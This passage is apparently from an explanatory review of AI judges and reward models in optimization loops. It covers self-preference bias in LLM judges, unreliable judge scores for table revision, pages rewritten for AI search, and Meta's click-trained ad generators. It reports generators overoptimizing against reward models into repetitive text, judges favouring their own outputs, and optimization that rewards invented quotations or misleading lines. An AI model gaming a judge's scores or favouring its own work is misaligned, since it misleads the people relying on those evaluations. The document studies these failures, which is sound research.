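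By this measure, small models showed the most bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Xu and colleagues found that larger models were more biased, but they were comparing AI writing with human writing. A large model may rank AI answers well and still undervalue a plainly written human summary.

The subtraction also depends on the gold judge, a panel of models, being unbiased. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge prefers its own 60 percent of the time, a true bias of 10 points. If the panel shares some of that bias and prefers the same answer 58 percent of the time, the DBG score is 2. If the panel is biased against the judge's style and prefers that answer only 45 percent of the time, the score is 15. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing panel members from outside the model families they test and by averaging three of them. Averaging works when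 the members' biases point in different directions.

Averaging ratings from more AI judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A panel made up entirely of AI models also can't reveal a preference for AI writing over human writing if every member has it.

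Human ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. Chen and colleagues' panel agreed with people on 74 of the 100 pairs checked, compared with about 54 expected by chance. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers labeled the same 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 266.

### Same text, different judges

Researchers can also separate bias from quality by comparing how different judges rank the same text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practicing US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabeled answers to every question. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher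 than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations between doctor and patient, the advantage fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Every judge ranks the same answer, so writing well does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference. But the comparison is with other AI judges, so a preference shared by all eight would not show up.

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to whole model families, which matters for companies that use a large model to judge the output of a smaller one from the same family. They tested four families, and no judge scored its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no such gap. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly, so these gaps overstated Qwen's bias and hid Yi's. Compared with the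 other judges' ratings of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points.

The average advantage across the four families was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings. A larger problem they found was that a judge changed its choice of winner in 55 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Researchers usually handle this by showing every pair in both orders.

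### Possible causes

Panickssery and co-authors (2024) offered self-recognition as an early explanation for this preference. They found that models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 could, to some extent, tell their own text from other text, and that models better at this preferred their own text more strongly. The correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could produce both.

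Wataoka and co-authors (2024) proposed instead that AI judges favor their own writing because it is familiar. Text that a language model finds easy to predict has low perplexity. They found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A model's own writing is easy for it to predict, so it could favor that writing without recognizing it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family as to text from other families. They report that accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent, but they treat that figure as a description, not as proof of cause.

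Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, with little change in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4, so style seems to matter a good deal. But the experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and self-recognition, because the rewriting makes a model's answers both less familiar to it and harder for it to recognize.

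AI judges may also prefer the writing of other models trained on the same data. When Chen and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset, both became less biased towards their own answers, probably because they came to write alike. Each would then judge the other's answers more fairly, but not necessarily those of a third model or a human writer.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that can process images. The researchers had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favored their own. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to a caption in which it had mistaken wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their average. LLaVA-1.5, an open model,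 also favored two successors that had inherited parts of its training. Koyama and colleagues suspect that the shared training caused this but cannot prove it, partly because companies don't publish the training data of commercial models. Their experiment covers text about images, so it doesn't show whether a judge would favor pictures it had generated itself.

### What a label can do

A label naming the author can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as a setting or an event, from a fixed list of 200, so their selections differed only in which elements they chose and not in wording. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

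Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Most of this difference came from good selections that other judges also scored highly. Chae and colleagues controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. After these adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

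The researchers then labeled each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges showed this effect. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered those for feasibility, so it did not make judges more generous on every criterion.

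Chae and colleagues take the unlabeled result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, since each model had a recognizable pattern of choices that should have been familiar to it. But a preference for certain story elements is different from a preference for predictable sentences. Their result fits equally well with the idea that self-preference depends on writing style, which the experiment had removed.

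Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the authors slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. The labels may explain the difference. The researchers showed the judges the models' actual names, which come with reputations, and a model may not connect a product name with itself as readily as it responds to the words "your own".

### Models that underrate themselves

Not all models favor their own answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, compared the scores ten models gave their own answers with the average scores from the other judges. On a set of difficult prompts called ArenaHard, the differences ranged from −38 percent for GPT-4o to +90 percent for GLM-4-flash, a small Chinese model. On the researchers' own dataset, they ranged from −21 to +56 percent.

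GPT-4o also showed the strongest preference of any model tested for its own résumé summaries over human ones. The two findings are compatible because a judge can undervalue its own work relative to other AI models' work and still rate both far above a human's.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found the same variety among 20 models. They used only pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, defined as scoring within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Two strong AI models scored the answers for $77.81. The researchers estimated that human ratings would have cost at least $5,000.

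The researchers counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74 percent of the time against a baseline of 43 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 percent of the time against a baseline of 42 percent.

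These figures depend on the two models used to decide which answers were equal. If those models overrate Claude's answers, for example, Claude will appear biased against its own answers when it correctly prefers a better one from another model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their human check, on a deliberately difficult sample, found 79.8 percent agreement on which pairs were equal.

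Some apparent self-preference may also come from judges that are unsure which text is better. Chae and colleagues cite work by Roytburg and co-authors (2026) that attributes almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality. This does not make the resulting decisions fairer, but it suggests that a more capable judge might help more than an instruction to be impartial.

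### Reducing the bias

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on the résumé judges. They told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a summary. Separately, they put each judge on a panel with two small models, LLaMA 3.2-1B and 3B, and took a majority vote. The table shows the remaining bias against human-written summaries, in points.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
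|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The panel reduced the bias more, but adding two voters who chose at random would also have halved it. If a large model chooses its own summary 91 times out of 100, two random voters lower that to about 70, and the gap between the two summaries shrinks from 82 points to 41. The small models may not be much better than chance. When Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.2-3B pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality, it chose the better one only 51 percent of the time. The reductions in the résumé experiment were greater than half, so random voting doesn't fully explain them. But Xu and colleagues measured only the panel's bias, not whether it could still identify the better summary.

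Koyama and colleagues did check accuracy. Their five-model panel had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel matched human ratings of captions slightly better than GPT-4o on one test and slightly worse on another. They used nearly 30,000 human ratings to choose and weight its models, so it relies on a fixed set of human judgments that the résumé panel doesn't have.

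A cheaper option is to divide the judge's task. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then took the majority of the five verdicts. In four strongly biased models, this reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average without making them noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounted for more than half of the reduction. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

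Other methods correct the scores afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats favoritism towards a model family as overconfidence about that family's answers and recalibrates the judge to remove it, along with similar errors for other groups of answers. Zhang and colleagues train a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On their own dataset, this narrowed the range of self-ratings to between −15 and +4 percent and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that if most judges share a bias, the method will pull the others towards it. The closer match with human rankings suggests that judges' individual biases were a bigger problem than shared ones, at least on this dataset.

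### When judge and generator come from the same family

Self-preference may do little harm in a loop that draws all its candidates from one generator, because giving every candidate the same bonus leaves their order unchanged. The bonus matters when the candidates have different authors, such as when a judge chooses between a copywriter's headline and one from its own model family. The 6.7-point family advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured could easily decide a close contest. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used ranking.

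Using a judge from a different model family than the generator keeps the judge from favoring its own writing, but doesn't remove the preference for AI writing that models share. A company that wants to know whether its copywriters are better than its generator therefore still needs people to compare the two.

A judge that favors predictable text will also tend to prefer the most typical of ten drafts from a single generator to an unusual one of equal quality. If engineers then train the generator to maximize the judge's score, it may drift towards its most predictable phrasing. This is an inference from the experiments on familiarity, none of which trained a generator on a self-preferring judge's scores.

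Xu and colleagues raise a similar possibility for hiring, a "lock-in" in which applicants adopt the style that the dominant model rewards until that style fills the applicant pool. They did not test this, because their simulation has no second round in which applicants respond to the results. The closest evidence they cite is a study of self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own output. Wenda Xu and co-authors (2024) found that self-refinement made text more fluent but also strengthened the model's preference for its own work.

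Engagement data could counteract this drift if readers ignored the drafts the judge liked best. But when the judge selects drafts before launch, readers never see the ones it rejects, so clicks can't reveal whether readers would have preferred them.

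## Judge scores as a guide for revising tables and web pages

An AI judge with no preference for its own writing can still be a poor guide for a generator. A judge can grade finished work if it separates good outputs from bad ones on average over many different tasks, but to guide revision it has to rank several nearly identical versions of the same output, and rank them the same way if asked again. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested how well judges rank such versions on a task where a computer can check the answers.

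### Copying tables from images

The generator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, receives a picture of a table and writes HTML, the code behind web pages, to reproduce it. The same model then acts as the judge, comparing the code with the picture, giving a score from 0 to 100 and listing up to five errors. The generator uses this list to write a new version. After seven revisions there are eight versions of each table. Kim ran this loop on 476 financial tables from the annual reports of large US companies and on 272 tables from a mixed collection of papers, textbooks, newspapers and handwritten notes.

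Both collections come with an answer key containing the correct HTML for every table. A standard measure called TEDS treats a table as a tree of rows and cells, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into another:

TEDS = 1 − (number of edits / size of the larger tree)

A version that needs 5 edits in a tree of 50 elements scores 0.9. No person judged any of the versions. The loop had no access to the key, which Kim used only afterwards to check the judge's decisions.

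The average score of the financial tables fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the seven revisions. Scores fell for 42 percent of these tables and rose for 24 percent, and about one in eight of the tables lost more than 0.1. The mixed tables' average barely changed, but 26 percent of them got worse and 21 percent got better.

### Choosing among eight versions

A company can use the version with the highest judge score instead of the last one. This is best-of-N selection with N = 8. The table shows the average change in TEDS from the first version under different selection rules.

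| Version chosen | Financial tables | Mixed tables |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0 | 0 |
| The last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| One at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Highest judge score, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| The best according to the answer key | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The last row shows that the loop produced better versions, but the judge mostly failed to find them. On the financial tables, every way of using its scores gave a worse result than keeping the first version. On the mixed tables, its choices achieved at most 28 percent of the possible improvement.

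Ties were a large part of the problem. About 80 percent of the judge's scores were 95 or higher. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them the same score in 49.1 percent of pairs for the financial tables and 37.5 percent for the mixed ones. Many ties hid real differences, since the judge still tied 42.2 percent of the financial pairs and 23.6 percent of the mixed pairs that were at least 0.05 apart on TEDS.

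Kim tested several judges, having them either score single versions or compare two directly. Of the combinations of judge, format and tie-breaking rule, only the original judge with ties going to the earliest version beat random choice on both collections. But the financial tables tended to get worse with each revision, so a rule that favors early versions does well there even if the scores carry no information. When Kim shuffled the scores to remove any information in them, the result on the financial tables was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the real scores.

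A judge that used a wider range of scores didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano tied on only 6.4 percent of differing pairs, but its rankings had almost no correlation with TEDS. In direct comparisons, the original judge agreed with TEDS about which version was better 48 to 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. When it scored the same versions three times, all three scores matched in only 69 percent of cases.

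A more cautious rule accepts a revision only if its score beats the current version's by a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, the mixed tables improved by 0.012, the best result of any rule that didn't use the answer key. But Kim chose that margin after seeing the results, and it still made the financial tables slightly worse on average. With margins of 60 points or more, the rule rejected every revision of the financial tables.

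### Why revision damaged correct tables

To test whether bad advice from the judge caused the losses, Kim ran the loop again without the judge's error lists, giving the generator only its previous version and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 financial tables that completed both runs, the average loss was 0.012 with or without the lists. The lists made the generator change more, but they didn't account for the average loss.

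Kim then told the generator to keep the previous version unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. Without error lists, this reduced the number of financial tables that lost more than 0.1 from 17 to 4 out of 476, but it didn't raise average accuracy. In a smaller exploratory run, restoring the error lists removed most of this protection. Severe losses occurred in 12 percent of financial tables with the lists, compared with 1 percent without them.

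Many of the judge's complaints concerned conventions. In one example, the generator correctly placed a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge objected that this obscured the hierarchy, so the generator turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. That design is reasonable for a web page, but it doesn't match the answer key. In a sample of 48 complaints, 28 conflicted with the key and only 12 identified clear errors. When the generator acted on a complaint about a clear error, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 cases, so accurate feedback can help.

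Kim accepts that part of the gap arose because the judge was sometimes right and the key followed a different convention. The study also didn't ask people which tables they found easier to use. But the task was to match the documents' own structure, and a judge without the key had to use its own standard.

The result also depends on the generator. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with an average of 0.57, and the loop raised it by 0.09. For that model, the judge's choices beat random ones under all three tie-breaking rules. Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06. A loop may therefore help a weak generator and harm a strong one, but six models are too few to establish a rule. The average loss for Gemini Flash Lite did not recur in later reruns of the unrestricted loop, so the size of that loss is less certain than the judge's failure to select good versions.

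### How selection magnifies errors

Choosing the version with the highest score also favors versions whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical version is then error. The winning score overstates quality more as the number of versions grows, by an average of about one standard deviation of the error with eight versions and about 1.8 with 100.

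Quality still improves in this simple case, but by less than the scores suggest. If the correlation between score and quality is r, selecting by score achieves a fraction r of the gain that a perfect judge would. None of Kim's judges had a correlation with TEDS above 0.13, so they would achieve at most about an eighth of the possible gain.

Quality can fall if the judge's largest errors favor bad outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this overoptimization in reward models, and Meta's engineers have seen a generator overfit to a model that predicts clicks (see the next section). Revision by a single model can also make the errors grow, as Wenda Xu and co-authors found for self-preference.

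Other evidence is mixed. Kim cites experiments in which training on a judge's scores made models better at following instructions, and others in which AI scores for revised essays drifted away from human scores. Judges trained on known correct answers can choose well among solutions to math problems. Kim therefore limits the conclusion to judges without an answer key or special training.

### From tables to advertising and prose

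Kim could check each of the judge's choices against an answer key using TEDS, which gives the same result every time, instead of relying on human raters who might disagree. TEDS also detects damage that a reader could miss, such as a merged cell in an otherwise convincing table.

The loop may behave differently on advertising copy, which has no single correct version. A headline can change completely and be just as good, while revision can only worsen a table that is already correct. First drafts of advertisements may also have more room for improvement, and Kim found the loop most useful in such cases. Clicks later provide evidence from outside the loop, though they don't measure quality.

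Without a key, it is also harder to tell whether the judge is wrong. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, tested a system that writes social media posts for brands, using 96 invented tasks. An AI judge scored every post three times, and its scores for brand consistency were within one point of each other 97 percent of the time. Two people reviewed posts from 24 of the tasks, and their agreement on the main measures was no better than chance. After a third person settled the largest disagreements, only one of the four effects measured by the AI judge went in the same direction in the human ratings. All four effects were small and statistically inconclusive, so this mismatch doesn't show that the judge was wrong, but the human ratings also couldn't confirm that its consistent scores were right.

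### Pages rewritten for AI search engines

Search services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews retrieve several web pages, and an AI model writes one answer that cites them. Publishers who want more citations can rewrite their pages to suit the model, a practice called generative engine optimization.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, describe a system that does this automatically. They measure a page's visibility by counting the words in every sentence that cites it. Earlier sentences count for more, and a sentence that cites several pages splits its credit among them. In a three-sentence answer, a 20-word opening sentence that cites only one page gives that page 20 points. The same sentence at the end gives it 7.4, or 3.7 if it also cites a second page.

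Testing every possible rewrite on the search engine would be slow and expensive, so a small language model, the "critic", stands in for it.

1. The researchers rewrite pages with nine basic strategies, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language, and record how much each one changes the page's visibility.
2. They train the critic to predict these gains from the search query, the page and the strategy. Training also rewards it for ranking strategies correctly, especially the best ones.
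3. A second model invents new strategies. The critic picks the most promising, and the engine tests those along with a few chosen at random.
4. The engine's results update the critic. The random choices matter because the critic would otherwise get feedback only on strategies it already favored.
5. To rewrite a new page, the system applies up to three strategies in a row, following the critic's predictions without consulting the engine.

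When an Alibaba model served as the search engine, visibility rose from 20.2 to 25.5. The best rival method reached 23.9. The system achieved 98 percent of its best performance with 700 engine tests, 41 percent of the full number.

The critic was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Before the updates in step 4, Yuan and colleagues scored its rankings on a scale where 100 means a perfect order. For the top choice, it scored 84 on the type of data used in training, 78 on passages from Bing searches and 68 on shopping pages. The full system still improved visibility on all three. The experiment used open models answering from a fixed set of pages as its engines, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a commercial search service.

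Yuan and colleagues tell the rewriting model not to invent sources or statistics, and they check that the new text resembles the original. But no step in the loop checks whether the rewritten page is true, and a page can closely resemble the original and still contain a false statistic.

Other experiments have been less strict about invented material. *Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system with simple rewriting methods, some of which allowed artificial quotations and invented sources. Adding quotations was the most effective single method on most measures. It even raised the judge's score for accurate attribution from 7.56 to 8.05. That score measures whether the search answer's claims come from the cited page, so a page with an invented quotation can still score well if the answer repeats the quotation correctly.

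Chen and colleagues' own system did much better, but one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the search queries and answers, edited the pages and scored the results. The researchers acknowledge that this may introduce bias. One possible source is the model's preference for its own output. Scores rose for about five rounds of editing, then levelled off or fell.

### Checking a judge against people

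Developers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. *From Experience to Skill* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for another system that rewrites pages for AI search. The judge's score combines a page's visibility in the answer with its influence on the content, and subtracts points for inaccurate attribution. Three people with a background in language technology used similar criteria to rate 100 search answers, some based on original pages and others on optimized ones. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings. In a separate check on 50 pairs of answers, the judge and the experts agreed 81.5 percent of the time.

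This is good evidence that the judge can grade a varied set of answers. But a correlation across many pages can be high even if the judge can't rank versions of the same page. Suppose 81 percent of the variation in both sets of scores comes from differences between pages, on which people and the judge agree perfectly. The rest comes from differences between versions of each page, on which their scores are unrelated. The overall correlation would be 0.81, but the judge would be useless for choosing a revision. Real judges are probably less extreme, but Kim cites a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 captured only 21 percent of the possible gain from best-of-N selection. Direct comparisons between outputs raised this to 61 percent.

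The human check also happened only once. Including optimized pages made the check more relevant, but a single overall correlation doesn't show whether agreement weakens as editing continues. The system's visibility scores peaked at about the fifth version, and edits after that could slightly reduce faithfulness to the source. Wu and colleagues call this "over-optimization fatigue" and recommend stopping early, with further human audits where mistakes would have serious consequences.

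The raters followed the same broad criteria as the judge, so their agreement with the judge is evidence that it applied those criteria correctly. Their agreement doesn't show that a more visible page gives the person searching a better answer.

### Recalibrating the judge

One possible fix is to keep comparing the judge's scores with human reference ratings and correct the judge when they diverge. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this loss of agreement "judge drift". Their system records the gap, then uses recent cases to rewrite the judge's instructions or add worked examples. It can make these changes on a schedule or whenever recent errors become too large.

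The tests used shopping-chatbot conversations that people had already rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run contained 500 chatbot turns, and in the drift tests the mix of good and bad ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

In one set of runs, a method that rewrites the scoring guide had cut the judge's typical error by 58 percent before the change, compared with the original instructions. Immediately after the change, the updated judge was 12 percent worse than the original. By the end of the run, after two more scheduled updates, it was again better than the original, by 25 percent. Tuning the judge to past cases may have made it less accurate on new ones, though Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. With this method, updating in response to recent errors instead of on a fixed schedule lowered the judge's typical error over the whole run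 from 0.53 to 0.47 points.

The researchers say they have not yet shown that the system is ready for production. They used one dataset, short runs and two judge models, and the correct human rating arrived immediately after every turn. Real feedback would be slower, rarer and more open to dispute.

The drift in these tests also came from a change in the conversations, not from a generator learning to raise its scores. In an optimization loop, the generator would learn to produce whatever the judge overrates under its current instructions, and each update to those instructions could create a new weakness to exploit. Old ratings would not cover the new outputs, so people would have to keep rating outputs for as long as the loop ran.

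## Meta's advertising text, optimized for clicks and email opens

Two systems at Meta improve advertising text using records of clicks and email opens instead of an AI judge's scores. For AdLlama, engineers used old click records to retrain the generator. A newer system, which Meta researchers described in July 2026, leaves the generator unchanged. A model trained on past experiments guides the generator's revisions, and a live test on millions of people determines the winning text.

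### From old advertisements to preference pairs

AdLlama is part of Text Generation, a feature of Meta's advertising software that launched in November 2023. The model suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions, edit them or ignore them. The feature's earlier models were trained only to imitate examples of good rewrites. A larger language model wrote all the examples for the first model, and Meta added some by human contractors for the second. The instructions for writing these examples were ordinary copywriting advice, such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question".

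Those examples contained no information about what readers respond to. Jiang and colleagues found it in an older tool, Multiple Text Options, which lets advertisers test several body texts of their own for the same advertisement while the image, title and target audience stay the same. When one text drew more clicks per showing than another, the researchers recorded the two as a preference pair, with the first as the winner. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 showings on Facebook, which left about 7 million pairs.

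Advertisers mostly want sales, but purchases are rare, so Jiang and colleagues used the click-through rate, which they describe as a proxy for purchases. At a click rate of 3 percent, showing an ad 2,000 times produces 60 clicks. If one clicker in 50 buys something, the ad produces about one sale, which is too few for ranking two texts.

The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. They also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts, and ranking mattered more for training the generator.

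The reward model, trained on 7 million examples, picked the winner in about 57 percent of new pairs, where guessing would give 50. The score is low partly because many of the pairs probably have the wrong winner. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent, and each has the minimum of 2,000 showings, the worse text will get more clicks about a third of the time. Even a perfect model would score well below 100 percent on such pairs.

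The pairs may also contain a bias that more data would not remove. Multiple Text Options steers delivery towards the texts that engage people most, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people. Yet Jiang and colleagues attribute the whole difference in clicks to the wording.

### Reward, drift and length

The generator then practiced on past advertisements, writing new versions for the reward model to score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trained it to maximize the average of

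reward − β × KL divergence − α × length

The first two terms are the usual ones, the reward model's score and a penalty for drift. The penalty here keeps the generator close to ordinary advertising prose. The last term subtracts α for every token in the text.

Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the generator tended to write texts that were too long. With a hypothetical α of 0.01, a version 20 tokens longer than another loses an extra 0.2 points. Ignoring the KL term, the longer version scores higher overall only if the reward model gives it at least a 55 percent chance of beating the shorter one. The reward model evidently scored long texts well, so it must have been people who judged them too long.

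The two penalties did not fully prevent overoptimization. The reward kept rising during training, but the texts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore released a version of the model from an earlier point in training. They chose it using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human comparisons, which was the only stage at which people judged AdLlama's writing directly.

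This was also a single round of the loop. The click records came from human-written texts, and AdLlama's own results never went back into its training. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding them back so the model can follow trends and try styles human advertisers haven't used. The problem with repetitive text could then return in every round, and people would have to check for it each time.

They also suggest weighting a text's click rate by how likely an advertiser is to select it. The generated text would probably fit advertisers' tastes better. But the generator would also learn how to win advertisers' approval, which would make that approval a weaker check on what it writes.

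### The 2024 test on Facebook

Between February 16 and April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the second imitation model. Over those 10 weeks the advertisers created about 640,000 text variations. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks in Facebook's mobile feed on all the new advertisements seeking an immediate response, such as a purchase or sign-up.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama |
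|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | about 3.1% | about 3.3% |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent.

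The raw figures show a larger difference, 3.04 percent versus 3.44 percent, a relative difference of 13 percent. Adjusting for the advertisers' earlier click rates, industries and other characteristics roughly halved the difference. Jiang and colleagues use the more cautious adjusted figure as their main result, and several other statistical models produced similar estimates.

The test compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better than people do. It also included advertisements in which the advertiser had used no AI text. Including them reduces the measured difference between the two models, so the effect on AI-written texts alone could be larger than 6.7 percent.

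However, some of the gain may come from the number of variations. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations, although they didn't create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, and the best of four texts will usually beat the best of three by the same writer. Extra variations could therefore raise the click rate even if the average text were no more attractive. Which explanation is right matters less to advertisers than to anyone who wants to know how training on clicks changed the writing.

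Advertisers also had to select a text before it could run. They judged each advertisement separately, and they are well placed to notice a wrong price or an unsuitable tone. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often advertisers rejected or corrected a suggestion, so it is hard to say how much of the quality control came from advertisers.

### A predictor that guides revision

Lee and colleagues describe a system that uses a click predictor without retraining the generator. The predictor is a small language model that they trained on an advertiser's own past experiments. These experiments assigned texts to people at random, unlike the records behind AdLlama.

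The generator first rewrites a human-written text five times. It then receives the predictor's ranking in a separate prompt, with instructions to explain what the top texts do better than the bottom ones and which words or structures lead to higher scores. Its answer guides the next five rewrites.

The predictor ranks the texts without giving reasons, so the language model's explanation of the ranking is a guess. It may be a good one, since language models contain a lot of information about advertising. But if a text ranked first because of a quirk in the predictor, the language model could still produce a plausible explanation and base the next five drafts on it.

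The system repeats this process many times in parallel, and human reviewers check the top text from each run. The published prompts call for texts that perform better on the chosen engagement measure and that "push the creative further", but they don't mention accuracy. The reviewers would therefore have to catch any false claim the generator introduces. Lee and colleagues do not describe the reviewers' criteria.

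### Thompson sampling

The main test used 50 versions of a promotional email, sent to 5.1 million people in three batches. In the first batch, each version went to an equal share of people. For the other two, Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which gives each version a share of recipients equal to its probability of being the best, based on the results so far.

For example, two subject lines might each go to 100 people, with the first getting 25 opens and the second 20. With so little data, the first has only about an 80 percent chance of being the better line, so it gets 800 of the next 1,000 emails and the second gets 200. If the first then gets 168 opens from its 800 emails and the second gets 50 from its 200, the second moves ahead over both batches, with an open rate of 23.3 percent to the first's 21.4 percent. The second now has about a 76 percent chance of being the better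 line, so it gets roughly three-quarters of the next batch. A line that was merely unlucky at first can recover this way, while a weak one soon stops receiving many emails.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations based on the results of the email test to compare Thompson sampling with an equal split. With 40 versions in the test, both methods almost always found one that beat the best human-written text once about 10,000 emails had gone out, but Thompson sampling lost fewer opens. If the average human-written email had an open rate of 20 percent, an equal split over 100,000 emails would lose 8.8 opens per 100 emails compared with sending everyone the best version, while Thompson sampling would lose 3.1.

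The technical name for this loss is "regret". It refers to the opens the sender missed, not to whether recipients regretted opening the email. If a misleading subject line gets the most opens, Thompson sampling will reduce the sender's regret by sending that line to more people while the test is still running.

### Forty AI texts against ten human ones

Lee and colleagues also tested a push notification and a second email.

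| | Main email | Push notification | Second email |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-revised texts | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Human-written texts | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Sample size | 5.1 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Best AI text compared with best human text | +45.1% | +46.7% | +36.2% |

These leads are too large to be noise. If the main test's three batches were the same size, each version went to about 34,000 people in the first batch. At an open rate of 20 percent, chance would typically shift a version's result by only about 1 percent of its value, compared with a lead of 45 percent.

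But 40 of the 50 texts were AI-revised, so the AI had many more chances to produce the best one. If all 50 came from the same bell curve, the best of the 40 would on average be 2.2 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of the 10 human texts only 1.5. The six most successful texts in the main test were all AI-revised, but this would happen about 24 percent of the time even if the AI and human writers were equally good. The top ten contained eight AI-revised texts and two human ones, the same proportions as in the whole test.

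At least half of the AI-revised texts did not beat the average human-written one. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat it, and at least two of those were written by humans.

Lee and colleagues could reply that a language model can produce 40 candidates at almost no cost, and a company needs only one of them to be excellent. The results support that claim well, but they don't show that the AI would beat copywriters who had the same number of attempts, or who could also revise their drafts using the predictor's ranking. The AI-revised texts also started from human-written ones, so the comparison was partly between people's first versions and an AI's revisions of them.

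### The highest-scored text finished 43rd

The email text that the predictor ranked first in the main test did worse than the average human-written text, and the text that won was ranked 19th. A company that relied on the predictor without running a live test would have sent a worse email than its own staff usually write.

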